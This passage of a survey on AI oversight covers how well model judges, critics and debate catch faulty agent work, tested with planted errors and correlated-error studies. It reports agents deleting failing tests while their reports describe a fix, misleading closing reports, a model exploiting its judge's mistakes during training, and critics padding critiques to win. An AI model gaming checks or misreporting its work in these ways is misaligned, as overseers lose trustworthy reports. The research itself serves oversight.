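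A fixed script that always followed the procedure produced 100 clean runs. Mohammadi then made 300 faulty runs, 50 for each of six kinds of fault. For each faulty run, he changed a single step of a correct run and replayed the edited steps, so that the log contained what the software would have returned. Four of the six kinds of fault left the reply to the customer unchanged.

A model with 14 billion parameters judged all 400 runs in two ways. First it saw only the customer's request and the agent's reply, and had to decide whether the reply resolved the request. Then it saw the whole log, with an instruction to check each step against the procedure. To separate real detection from general suspicion, Mohammadi used paired discrimination:

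paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

It is 1 for a judge that flags every faulty run and none of the originals, and 0 for a judge that flags both equally often.

| Planted fault | Flagged from the reply | Paired discrimination | Flagged from all steps | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looked up the order again instead of reading the refund policy | 34% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
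| Looked up the policy for an invented product | 34% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Paid a refund without checking eligibility | 74% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Refunded the wrong amount | 76% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Stopped before resolving the request | 100% | 0.66 | 96% | 0.96 |
| Added an invented promise to the reply | 50% | 0.16 | 18% | 0.18 |
| None (clean runs) | 33% | | 0% | |

The first four kinds of fault left the reply unchanged, so the judge that saw only the reply could not detect them. It still flagged up to 76% of them, a figure that on its own might wrongly suggest that reading the reply is a decent way to catch a wrong refund.

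The judge's flags depended on the type of request. It flagged 13 of 17 clean runs that ended in a full refund, but none of the 50 clean runs where the agent passed on a request because the refund period had expired, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to someone else. The two faults with the highest rates could occur only where the customer was due a refund, which is where the judge already tended to flag clean runs. When Mohammadi repeated the test with a newer version of the software that runs the model, the judge flagged only 20% to 26% of the same four kinds of fault, and its paired discrimination was still zero.

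The problem is even clearer with a smaller model of 8 billion parameters, which was supposed to check every step. It flagged 99% of the faulty runs, more than any other judge in the study, but it also flagged every clean run.

### What the better judge missed

The 14-billion-parameter model did very well on the first four faults when it checked every step, and it flagged none of the 100 clean runs. With so few clean runs, its actual rate of false alarms could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of real runs had faults, only about 55% of its flags would be correct.

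The judge was much worse at checking the reply. For the last kind of fault, Mohammadi added one of four invented sentences to the reply, such as a claim that the agent had also cancelled a subscription. Nothing in the log mentioned a subscription, but the judge went through all six steps, concluded that the agent had followed the procedure, and gave 92% confidence that the run was sound. It caught the sentence about a voucher all 8 times, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. In at least 11 of its misses, the judge mentioned the invented claim in its written reasoning and accepted it.

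This matters for closing reports, which consist of claims like these. A judge can have the full record and still not compare the report with it. A majority vote of three attempts by the same model didn't help, because in 32 of the 42 cases the vote missed, none of the attempts noticed the invented promise.

The two set-ups differed in both what the judge saw and what it had to do, so Mohammadi published his predictions and then tested the other two combinations. Both differences mattered. A judge that saw only the reply but had to check each step still couldn't detect the first four faults. A judge that saw every step but only had to assess the reply caught every unauthorized refund, but only 6 of the 50 cases where the agent looked up the order again instead of reading the policy. Its paired discrimination on the four faults was 0.69, compared with 1.00 for the judge that saw every step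 and had to check each one.

The exact rates may not carry over to other systems because they come from one simulated desk, two small models and faults that each broke a single rule. In the runs with a wrong refund, the reply still stated the correct amount because the reply came from the original run. When Mohammadi had a model act as the agent, it always stated the amount it had refunded, so a judge reading only the reply might be more likely to catch the error with real agents.

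### The same test with medical records

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) applied the method to agents that look up information and place orders in a test system containing de-identified patient records. Ghafouri planted 416 errors, such as a dose ten times too high or a skipped laboratory check, in correct runs and had six models judge the altered runs. She also made 60 harmless edits, such as changing the order of fields in a request, to test whether the judges reacted to the editing itself.

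Judges that saw only the task and the final answer flagged 56% of the correct runs, and their paired discrimination was −0.01 on errors that left the answer unchanged. Yet they flagged 89% of the 12 most dangerous errors, none of which had changed the answer. Judges with the same instruction and the full log flagged 92% of those errors. A hospital that compared only the raw catch rates might see little reason to pay for judges that read the full log.

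When the judges were shown the agent's actions and told to examine each step, their discrimination on these errors rose to 0.46. Also showing them what the record system had returned raised it to 0.81 and cut false alarms from 39% to 7%.

Adding the agent's reasoning did not improve results overall, and it lowered detection of misreported clinical values by 18 percentage points. Ghafouri's planted values could appear in the reasoning as well as the answer, so the judges may have taken agreement between the two as confirmation. Work summaries could have the same effect, since an agent's account of its work can make a judge less accurate even when the judge has the evidence to contradict it.

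### Planting errors at both levels

These experiments varied what the judge could see, but the judges didn't read a separately written summary that could have its own errors. The proposed plan below extends the design to both the AI's work and the summary.

Suppose a developer has 200 sound code changes and makes a faulty copy of each, in which the agent deleted the failing test instead of fixing the bug. The developer also writes two closing reports for each pair. One describes a proper fix and the other admits to deleting the test. Each report can go with either version of the code, which gives four combinations. The developer shows some judges only the report and others the report with the full record. These rejection rates are made up:

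| Code | Closing report | Judge sees the report | Judge sees the report and the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Describes a fix | 10% | 8% |
| Test deleted | Describes a fix | 10% | 60% |
| Sound | Admits deleting the test | 85% | 30% |
| Test deleted | Admits deleting the test | 85% | 90% |

The second row has an error only in the code, the third only in the report, and the fourth in the code with a report that describes it accurately. Each comparison isolates something different:

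- **Acting on a visible error.** With the report alone, judges reject 85% of the deleted tests that the report admits and 10% of the sound changes with a truthful report. The gap of 75 points shows how well they respond when the summary reveals the problem. If this gap is small, better summaries won't help much.
- **Finding a hidden error.** With the record, they reject 60% of the deleted tests that the report conceals and 8% of the sound changes, a gap of 52 points.
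- **Believing the report over the record.** Even with the record, they reject 30% of sound changes when the report wrongly admits to deleting a test. That is 22 points more than when the report is accurate.
- **Checking the experiment.** With the report alone, the first two rows have to match apart from chance, because the judges see identical text. A real difference would mean that something else, such as a file name, had revealed which code was faulty.

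Another group of judges should see the record without any report. If they reject 75% of the deleted tests and 8% of the sound changes, their gap is 67 points. In that case, the reassuring report narrowed the gap by 15 points because it drew attention away from the evidence.

So far the developer has written the reports, but to test the whole process, the usual summarizer has to write a new report for each of the 200 faulty changes. Suppose 140 of these reports reveal the deleted test. Judges who see only the reports would reject 119 of those 140 changes and 6 of the other 60. They would approve the remaining 75, which include 54 masked errors and 21 that the reports revealed. If every report revealed the deleted test, the judges would catch 45 more errors. If they instead caught every error that the current reports reveal, they would catch 21 more. Giving them the record along with the current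 reports would let them catch 37 more.

Errors can be lost between the levels in real systems too. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes a model that reviews scientific papers and keeps a log of what it finds. The model caught 27% of the errors planted in 115 papers, more than the systems it was compared with. In some of the failures, it had logged the error but left it out of the review. A test based only on the final review would wrongly count these as errors the model never found.

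### When the summary describes the source

The same three placements mean something else for a source summary. In the office worker's lease example, the letter is the output and the digest is the source summary:

| Where the error is | What the worker sees | Likely result without the lease |
|---|---|---|
| Letter only | The letter and the digest disagree | The worker catches it |
| Digest only | The letter and the digest disagree | The worker rejects a correct letter |
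| Both | The letter and the digest agree | The worker approves a wrong letter |

The dangerous errors with a closing report are those that appear only in the output, while with a digest they are those that appear in both texts. If a developer tested a digest by planting errors only in the letters, the test would mostly measure whether workers notice that the two texts contradict each other. The scheme could then get an excellent result even if it missed every error the texts share.

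Tests with human judges need extra precautions. Nobody should judge both versions of the same output, because the second would remind them of the first. Planted errors should be rare. Three quarters of Mohammadi's runs were faulty, and a person who found faults that often would soon look for them more carefully than in ordinary work. The developer also has to keep the planted errors out of anything it releases.

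It helps to save exactly what each judge saw. *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (2026) describes a case in which the material given to the judges left out some of the agent's tool calls. Restoring them changed one judge's measured contrast from 13 to 2. A fault like that in the test could be mistaken for a difference between summarizers.

### When experts know the answer

Another way to test assisted judges is to use questions that experts can answer but the judges can't. Ajeya Cotra proposed this design, called sandwiching, in 2021. The model's ability lies between the judges' and the experts', and the judges have to get good answers out of the model without the experts' help. The experts' answers then show how well the judges did.

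Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a simplified version with two sets of multiple-choice questions. One set came from specialist exams. The other was about short stories of around 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. Participants could ask a chatbot anything.

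| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, at its best | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People and an unreliable model did better together than either did alone. On the stories, people found it useful to ask the model for a quotation that contained the answer and then look for it in the text. Using the model to find the right passage is safer than trusting its account of the whole story. They found it less useful for questions of interpretation, where it tended to invent things.

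The model also made participants more confident. On the exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, slightly above their accuracy. When the group's combined answer had the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was wrong 19% of the time on the exams and 12% of the time on the stories. Some participants had accepted false claims that sounded plausible.

Bowman and colleagues presented this experiment as a proof of concept. Only ten people took part, and the researchers excluded two of them because they had done so well without help. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which a person overseeing a real system wouldn't. Their accuracy barely improved between the first and second halves of the assisted questions, so seeing the answers may not have affected the results much. The model is far behind current ones, so the experiment is now more useful for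 its design than for its percentages.

### Separating a good judge from an honest agent

Even with known answers, the accuracy of assisted judges can be misleading. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes a hypothetical judge who believes whatever the agent says. If the agent picks the correct answer 90% of the time, the judge will also be right 90% of the time, despite providing no oversight. The judge's accuracy would fall sharply if the agent began to lie.

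They propose measuring how much better an agent does by telling the truth. The researchers have the agent argue for the true answer, and separately for a false one, and record the probability that the judge gives to the agent's answer each time:

agent score difference = log p(true) − log p(false)

If the judge gives 0.8 to the true answer and 0.6 to the false one, the difference in their natural logs is about 0.29. A judge who believes everything gives 1 to both, for a difference of zero. As with paired discrimination, a judge who reacts the same way to good and bad work gets no credit. The measure also shows which behavior the judge's ratings would reward in training.

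In a small demonstration, GPT-4o mini acted as the judge on 100 school mathematics questions. When the judge read one argument from the agent, the agent had no more incentive to be truthful than when the judge answered without help. The incentive was significantly weaker when the judge could also question the agent, and strongest when two agents debated. Reading one argument is similar to reading a closing report, and questioning the agent is similar to asking it about that report.

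The experiment used only one judge model, and the agents argued for false answers because the researchers told them to. A model that had learned to mislead through training might be better at it. Tests of closing reports have the same limitation when a developer writes the false reports or asks a model to write them.

### Finding the right fault

A judge can reject faulty work for the wrong reason. A developer who then repairs the wrong function will send back code that still has the bug. In Mohammadi's experiment, the judge that checked every step caught 257 of the 300 faults but gave the wrong type for 74 of them, although some of the types overlapped.

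Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, built five datasets to test this. They cover medicine, law, science, mathematics, programming and Lojban, a constructed language with strict grammar. Each contains long solutions or arguments, with expert notes on what is wrong with the flawed ones. The errors came about in different ways:

- In one set of medical questions, they were GPT-4's own mistakes.
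- In the mathematics set, GPT-4 planted errors in correct solutions, and the researchers reviewed and revised them.
- In a set of graduate-level science questions, experts rewrote most of the planted errors to make them harder for a non-expert to notice.
- In the programming set, GPT-4 planted bugs, and the researchers kept those that it then failed to find.

On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but much worse at locating the flaw. A clinician working alone correctly classified 58% of GPT-4's medical answers, and identified the same problem as a colleague in 34% of the flawed ones. The hardest explanations to judge were those with the right verdict about a program but the wrong reasons. Programmers agreed on what was wrong with these only 26% of the time.

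Some of this disagreement arises because experts can reasonably describe the same flaw in different ways. The researchers had also picked medical questions that GPT-4 usually got wrong. For 97 of the 319 questions, neither of the two clinicians chose the answer in the official key, even though they typically spent about half an hour on each. A developer who plants an error in a correct output at least knows where that error is.

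*Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) studied errors that arose naturally rather than planted ones. Models judged each step of real agent runs in customer service and data analysis, and experienced data scientists then graded 1,131 of the models' criticisms. They found 49% fully correct. Another 26% pointed to the right step but explained the problem badly, and 25% should not have been made. The paper reports about 88% agreement on location and 65% on reasoning for the strongest judge, but in its published counts, pooled over all the runs, no judge exceeds 60% on reasoning.

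The graders checked only the steps that a judge had flagged. This already took them 20 to 30 minutes per run, and searching the other steps would have taken too long. Pisupati and colleagues can therefore measure how often a criticism is right, but they can't count the errors that every judge missed, which include any masked errors. Planting known errors solves that problem, provided they are enough like the real ones.

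### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

Mohammadi compared planted faults with natural ones by letting the 14-billion-parameter model run the support desk in 60 conversations. An automatic checker found faults in 13 of them, and in all 13 the agent had stopped too early. The judge that checked every step caught only 6 of these, though it had caught 44 of 50 planted faults of the same kind.

In the planted cases, the agent ended by telling the customer that it was looking into the request and would get back to them. In the seven real cases that the judge missed, the agent had looked up the order and then written a reply that read as if it had resolved the request. The planted fault was easier to catch because the work looked unfinished. Thirteen cases are very few, and the model was judging its own work, but the difference should worry developers because a test with planted errors may overstate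 how well the judge catches real ones.

Planted errors can each look realistic and still not match the mix of errors that occurs in real work. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), people mistook 84% of the model-written faulty programs for students' work and rated the model's errors as more plausible than the students'. But the model mostly produced neat programs with a single logical mistake, while the students' errors were messier and more varied.

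The wording of a planted error can also give it away. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had a model insert 1,164 contradictions into AI research papers. People checked 50 of them and found that 34% didn't fit well with the surrounding sentences. A judge might notice the poor fit without understanding the contradiction. The review systems in the study were also less likely to catch contradictions further from a paper's main claims, so the test result depends on where the developer puts the errors.

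The type of planted error also matters. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) reports that models found most of the false findings planted in radiology reports, but undercounted missing findings when a report had more than one. A test with mostly false statements would make such a judge look better than it is. *Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (2026) similarly warns that when testing judges of software diagrams, easy planted errors can raise the overall score and hide weakness on subtle ones. Still, planted errors and human annotation led to the same conclusions about which models and instructions worked better. A developer can probably trust planted errors more for comparing two ways of summarizing than for estimating how many real errors either would miss.

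One improvement is to copy real mistakes. In *Mubric* (2026), a model compares better and worse responses to the same task, lists what is wrong with the worse ones, and turns recurring defects into instructions for planting similar errors elsewhere. A developer could do the same with errors found in random audits. This would still miss errors that auditors overlook. Recchia and colleagues also point out that a model trying to avoid detection may make different errors from those in their datasets.

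Even a well-worded planted error differs from a natural one if the developer adds it to a finished output, because the summarizer then reads that output without having made the mistake itself. In practice, one misreading can cause the same error in both the output and its summary. A developer can imitate this by planting the error earlier, for example by changing the notice period from three months to two in the copy of the lease that the chatbot reads. The letter and the digest should then both give two months, while the worker can still open the genuine lease. This tests whether the worker would catch a shared mistake, but the developer would need to audit ordinary letters and digests to find out how often the chatbot makes one.

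## Asking a second model to check the first

If planted errors keep getting past a judge, the developer can give the judge an assistant, either another model or a fresh copy of the one that did the work. The assistant can criticize the work, answer questions about it or argue against approving it. It can reveal an error that a summary hid if it sees more than the judge and hasn't made the same mistake.

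### Critics that read the passage

In early OpenAI work on critiques, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to summarize one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to point out flaws in such summaries (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*). The critic read both the text and the summary. In one example from their data, a story about a quiet king ends by calling him "Minecraft Steve". The summary places the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that the summary should mention the video game.

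Labelers then listed every flaw they could find in summaries of texts they hadn't seen before, reading only as much of each text as they needed. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could copy, edit or ignore. Labelers with critiques found about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer. They found at least one flaw in 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% for those working alone.

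People who see a list of complaints may simply accept bad ones, so the researchers also had labelers write summaries with a deliberate flaw that was hard to notice. Other labelers found this flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without them. The people who wrote the summaries said that 71% of the criticisms made with this help were valid, compared with 73% of those made without it, so the extra criticisms were about as good as the rest.

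Even with help, labelers missed more than half of the planted flaws. Because people had written these summaries, the 45% doesn't measure how well a model catches its own misreadings. The model criticized its own summaries in another part of the experiment, but nobody knew how many flaws those summaries contained.

Most of the model's critiques pointed out missing content, although the models that Fox and colleagues tested as judges were often little better than guessing at spotting omissions. The difference may be because each summary here answered a question. A critic that knows the summary should describe the setting, for example, has something specific to look for.

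### Flaws a model recognizes but doesn't state

A critic may have information about a flaw that never reaches its critique. To measure this, Saunders and colleagues also trained the model to estimate the chance that a summary was flawed, without naming the flaw. They then compared two ways of choosing between a pair of summaries:

- The model picks the summary that it rates as less likely to be flawed.
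- The model criticizes both summaries, people judge whether each critique is valid and how serious the flaw is, and the summary with the less serious flaw wins.

Choosing by the model's estimates gave better summaries than choosing by its critiques, so the model used something in its estimates that it left out of its critiques. The gap was about the same in small and large models. On addition problems and reading-comprehension questions, however, choosing by the critiques worked better.

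The gap doesn't prove that the model was hiding flaws. The researchers point out that it might have recognized a labeler's writing style and predicted a flaw because that person's summaries usually had problems. A developer can use the estimate without knowing its basis. A summary with a high estimated chance of a flaw but no convincing critique is a good candidate for a full reading.

### CriticGPT and invented bugs

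Two years later, OpenAI applied the idea to code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that comments on short pieces of code. Contractors added subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written, and checked that an existing critic missed each bug at least once in three tries. They then ranked several critiques of the edited code, and OpenAI used these rankings to train CriticGPT through RLHF.

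CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around 50 minutes on each review. On errors that ChatGPT had made by itself, people preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time. A person had already noticed these errors, so the comparison excludes errors that people miss, which matter most here.

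CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and criticized trivial points more often than people did. Longer critiques identified more real bugs but also reported more false ones. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance, but didn't know which setting would be best for training.

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft produced critiques about as thorough as CriticGPT's own, with fewer invented bugs. They often deleted its comments but less often added new ones, so a bug that CriticGPT missed would probably be missing from the final critique too.

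The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called "flawless", which is close to an audit of approved work. Most of these answers weren't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. People who re-reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time.

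The rise from 6% to 24% can't be used to measure how much the critiques helped people, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. If CriticGPT tended to flag worse answers, the rate would have risen even if nobody had read the critiques. Some reviewers may also have believed flaws that CriticGPT invented. But a list with several times the usual share of bad answers is still useful to a developer deciding which approved work to reopen.

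### When a critique helps the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested the use of critics when judges were weaker than the models they judged. The tasks were programming problems and visual logic puzzles with known answers. In the basic version, a model solved the problem and argued for its solution. The other version added a critic, which said whether it agreed and why.

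The critic improved the judges' results in three of the five model pairings, by 7 to 16 points on a score that counts both missed errors and false alarms. In these three, the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right solutions it rejected stayed about the same. The critic made no difference in the other two pairings.

In the three pairings where a critic helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. If a critic claims that a program fails on an empty list, for example, the judge can work through the program with an empty list. In the two pairings without a benefit, the judges tended to summarize the disagreement and checked much less than they did without a critic, so a weak critic can make a judge more passive. Five pairings are too few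 to be sure of the cause, since the three that benefited also involved the most capable models.

A single critique provided nearly all the benefit. Removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a developer could start with just an output, a critique and a judge.

### Why the critic needs the record

The judges in that experiment saw the whole problem and the whole solution. When the judge has only a summary, the critic has to supply what the summary leaves out, which it can't do if it reads only that summary. It could still notice a contradiction in the summary, but the limit on judges who see identical views also applies to critics.

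Suppose the office worker's digest leaves out the lease's charge for leaving without written notice, and the chatbot's letter tells the tenant that a phone call is enough. A critic that reads only the letter and the digest finds no conflict, but one that reads the lease objects to the letter and quotes clause 31: "A tenant who leaves without written notice shall pay two months' rent." The worker asks whether any other clause changes this. The critic quotes clause 32, which waives the charge only for tenants who leave after a fire. The worker opens both clauses in the ninety-page lease, reads perhaps a hundred words, and rejects the letter.

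The worker can use an ordinary text search to confirm that clause 31 contains the words the critic quoted, but still has to trust the critic not to have left out another clause that matters. If clause 32 had waived the charge for everyone and the critic had left it out, the accurate quotation from clause 31 would have led the worker to reject a correct letter.

When a critic finds nothing, it is also hard to tell whether the letter is correct or the critic missed the clause. Only an audit or a test with planted errors can show how often the critic misses errors.

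For a coding agent, the critic needs the code and the log of actions. It should probably read these before the agent's own account of its work, because Ghafouri found that judges missed more misreported clinical values when they also saw the agent's reasoning.

### How often models make the same mistakes

A second model can read the whole lease and still misunderstand clause 31 in the same way as the model that wrote the letter. The more often this happens, the less a second opinion helps.

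Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a measure of similarity called CAPA, for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement. It compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree if their mistakes were unrelated:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A value of 0 means that the models agree no more than two independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 is the maximum. The full version uses the probabilities that each model gives to every possible answer, but the measure can also be calculated from the chosen answers alone.

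For example, suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If they were independent, they would both be right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%, and they would choose the same wrong option in a third of the cases where both were wrong. Their expected agreement is therefore about 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80% of the questions, their CAPA is (0.8 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42.

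Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more capable models were more similar, so their mistakes overlapped more.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guesses among the wrong answers. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and about 13%. More accurate models again had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

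Later measurements mostly agree:

- Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they err on exactly the same items. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.
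- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models knew the answer to 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right only 84.3% of the time, and the best single model did better, at 90.5%.
- *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of judge.

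Some recent results are more encouraging. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had models check whether agents' work met written requirements. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. On coding tasks, GPT-5.4 was unusually strict, often treating optional conditions as requirements.

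These tasks are closer to judging an agent's report than multiple-choice questions are, so the low overlap deserves some weight. But the overlap figures don't seem to be adjusted for chance. If overlap is the share of all errors that both judges made, two independent judges who are each wrong 20% of the time would have an overlap of only 11%, so the reported figures could still reflect some correlation.

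*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that agreement among different models identified correct answers better than a single model checking its own answers, on all seven benchmarks. The advantage held with a panel that included Claude Opus 4.8. Even when models' errors are correlated, they can differ enough for a second model to be useful, especially when the alternative is a model that checks itself.

### Models' preference for their own writing

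A model may also prefer its own work for reasons other than correctness. Goel and colleagues cite earlier studies that found model judges were biased towards their own outputs. A common remedy is to use a different model as the judge, but their own study found that judges also favor models similar to themselves.

In one study, nine models judged the answers of 39 others to exam questions, without access to the correct answers. The more similar a model was to the judge, the higher the score the judge gave it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation is fair, since a model that resembles a good judge probably gives good answers. But the relationship held for every judge after the researchers adjusted for accuracy, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers to be correct, and 67% of a Llama model's. The Llama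 model was more accurate, scoring 51% on the multiple-choice version of the questions, compared with 41% for the small Qwen model.

Kim and colleagues suggest that this kind of favoritism arises because a judge marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same answer itself. In their tests, judges overestimated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company. They also underestimated stronger models, because they rejected correct answers to questions they would have got wrong.

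If a preference comes from shared mistakes, hiding the author's name won't remove it. The judge has to get the correct answer from somewhere else, such as the lease or a test it can run.

### What a checker from another family adds

Models in the same family, such as Qwen or Gemini, come from one company and share much of their design. Picking a checker from another family is easy, but the measured benefit is small. Kim and colleagues found that, after adjusting for accuracy, having the same developer raised two models' agreement on wrong answers by about 2 percentage points on one leaderboard and 7 on another. Sharing an architecture added another 8 points on the second leaderboard.

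Among the strongest models, Hossain and colleagues found almost the same average error correlation between Gemini models (0.40) as between frontier models from different companies (0.42). In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a large Qwen model's errors matched those of a Gemma model more closely than those of a smaller Qwen model (0.78 compared with 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance).

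Differences in ability reduced the correlation much more. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between frontier judges and small open-weight ones. The table turns their averages into rough numbers for 1,000 comparisons, assuming that frontier judges are right 92% of the time and the small ones 66%:

| Judge | Checker | Judge's errors | Errors the checker disputes | Errors both make | Correct verdicts the checker disputes |
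|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | 340 | 180 | 160 | 180 |
| Frontier | Frontier | 80 | 32 | 48 | 32 |
| Frontier | Small | 80 | 44 | 36 | 304 |

A second frontier model disputes 40% of the first one's errors. It would dispute 92% if the two models' errors were independent. The small model disputes slightly more of the first model's errors than the second frontier model does, but it also disputes 304 correct verdicts, which somebody would have to check.

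A second opinion seems to help less as models improve. A checker disputes 53% of the errors among the small judges, but only 40% among the frontier judges. Even so, the number of errors that both models make falls from 160 to 48, so the stronger pair is still much safer. Developers may wrongly treat agreement between two frontier models as nearly independent confirmation. Hossain and colleagues estimate that the votes of their three frontier judges provided only about as much evidence as 1.4 independent votes.

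Nobody knows why the strongest models make such similar errors. Hossain and colleagues trained three small models on preferences to test whether this kind of training was responsible, but the correlation between the models' errors fell slightly.

These numbers may not apply directly to summaries, because most come from exam questions and choices between pairs of responses. The correlation on a company's own contracts or agent logs could be higher or lower. Still, the gain from using a second model from another family looks modest compared with what Mohammadi's judge gained from checking the full log.

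### Questioning a single model

A person who doubts a summary can also question the model that wrote it. Researchers call it consultancy when one model argues for an answer and a judge asks it questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews experiments in which judges did worse with a single adviser than with two models arguing for opposite answers. Human judges made many of their errors because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

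One criticism of these experiments is that they made the adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time, unlike a model that gives its best answer. Elasky and colleagues responded by letting the adviser choose its answer, and adding a critic still helped in three of their five pairings. In a preliminary test, letting the judge ask questions between rounds had no significant effect on accuracy.

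The worker can learn more by asking for something they can look up, such as the clause that sets the notice period. Bowman and colleagues' participants similarly asked for quotations.

### Debate about a text the judge can't read

In a debate, two models argue for opposite verdicts and a judge decides who is right. In the lease example, one model would argue that the letter is correct and the other that it isn't, and both could quote the lease. If the critic quoted clause 31 and ignored a waiver in clause 32, its opponent would have an incentive to quote clause 32.

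Researchers have often tested debate with short stories. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) describes the usual set-up, in which both debaters read the story and the judge sees only the debate. The judge is in a similar position to someone who relies on summaries.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments on debate. In the first ones, short debates didn't help judges. In later ones, debate beat a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, and a stronger model's debates could help a weaker judge.

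Debate's advantage gets smaller when the judge can read the text too. Elasky and colleagues take this as a sign that debate helps partly by bringing evidence to the judge's attention, rather than by making the judge better at checking an answer. A person with a faulty summary needs this help finding the missing evidence.

Carro and colleagues also ran new experiments, which collected 507 human judgments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known developments in science and technology, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. People chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading a debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

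The starting figures are low partly because the researchers wanted about half the judges to begin with a false belief about the topic. Even so, 57.6% isn't far above the 50% that guessing would give. Combining several judges' votes in a weighted vote did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Debate helped AI judges less reliably than it helped people. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though its decline may be due to chance. A developer that tests debate with people can't assume that the benefit will carry over when it replaces them with a cheaper model.

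### Training against a critic

Debate can also change what a model learns. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

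In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that argued against each solution and earned whatever reward the solver lost. With the critic, the judge stayed good at telling right answers from wrong ones for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly.

The gain in peak accuracy is small. The more important result is that accuracy then held steady instead of declining, since a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. The model learned to exploit an even weaker judge sooner, but letting the solver reply to the critic made up for this. Replies made no difference in the tests by Elasky and colleagues, which involved no training, so replies may matter mainly when the models can learn from the outcome.

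### Objections to debate

The critic can learn to exploit the judge too. Before Kenton and colleagues limited critique length, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards longer text. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. The researchers admit that the limits can also keep a critic from explaining a complicated flaw clearly. When checking a summary, a critic can at least use its 150 words to point the judge to a passage to read in full.

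Falsehoods may also be more persuasive than the truth. When Carro and colleagues had panels of similar judges discuss their verdicts, a judge in the minority was more likely to abandon a correct answer than a wrong one. The pattern reversed with more varied panels. Having judges vote without discussion also avoids the problem.

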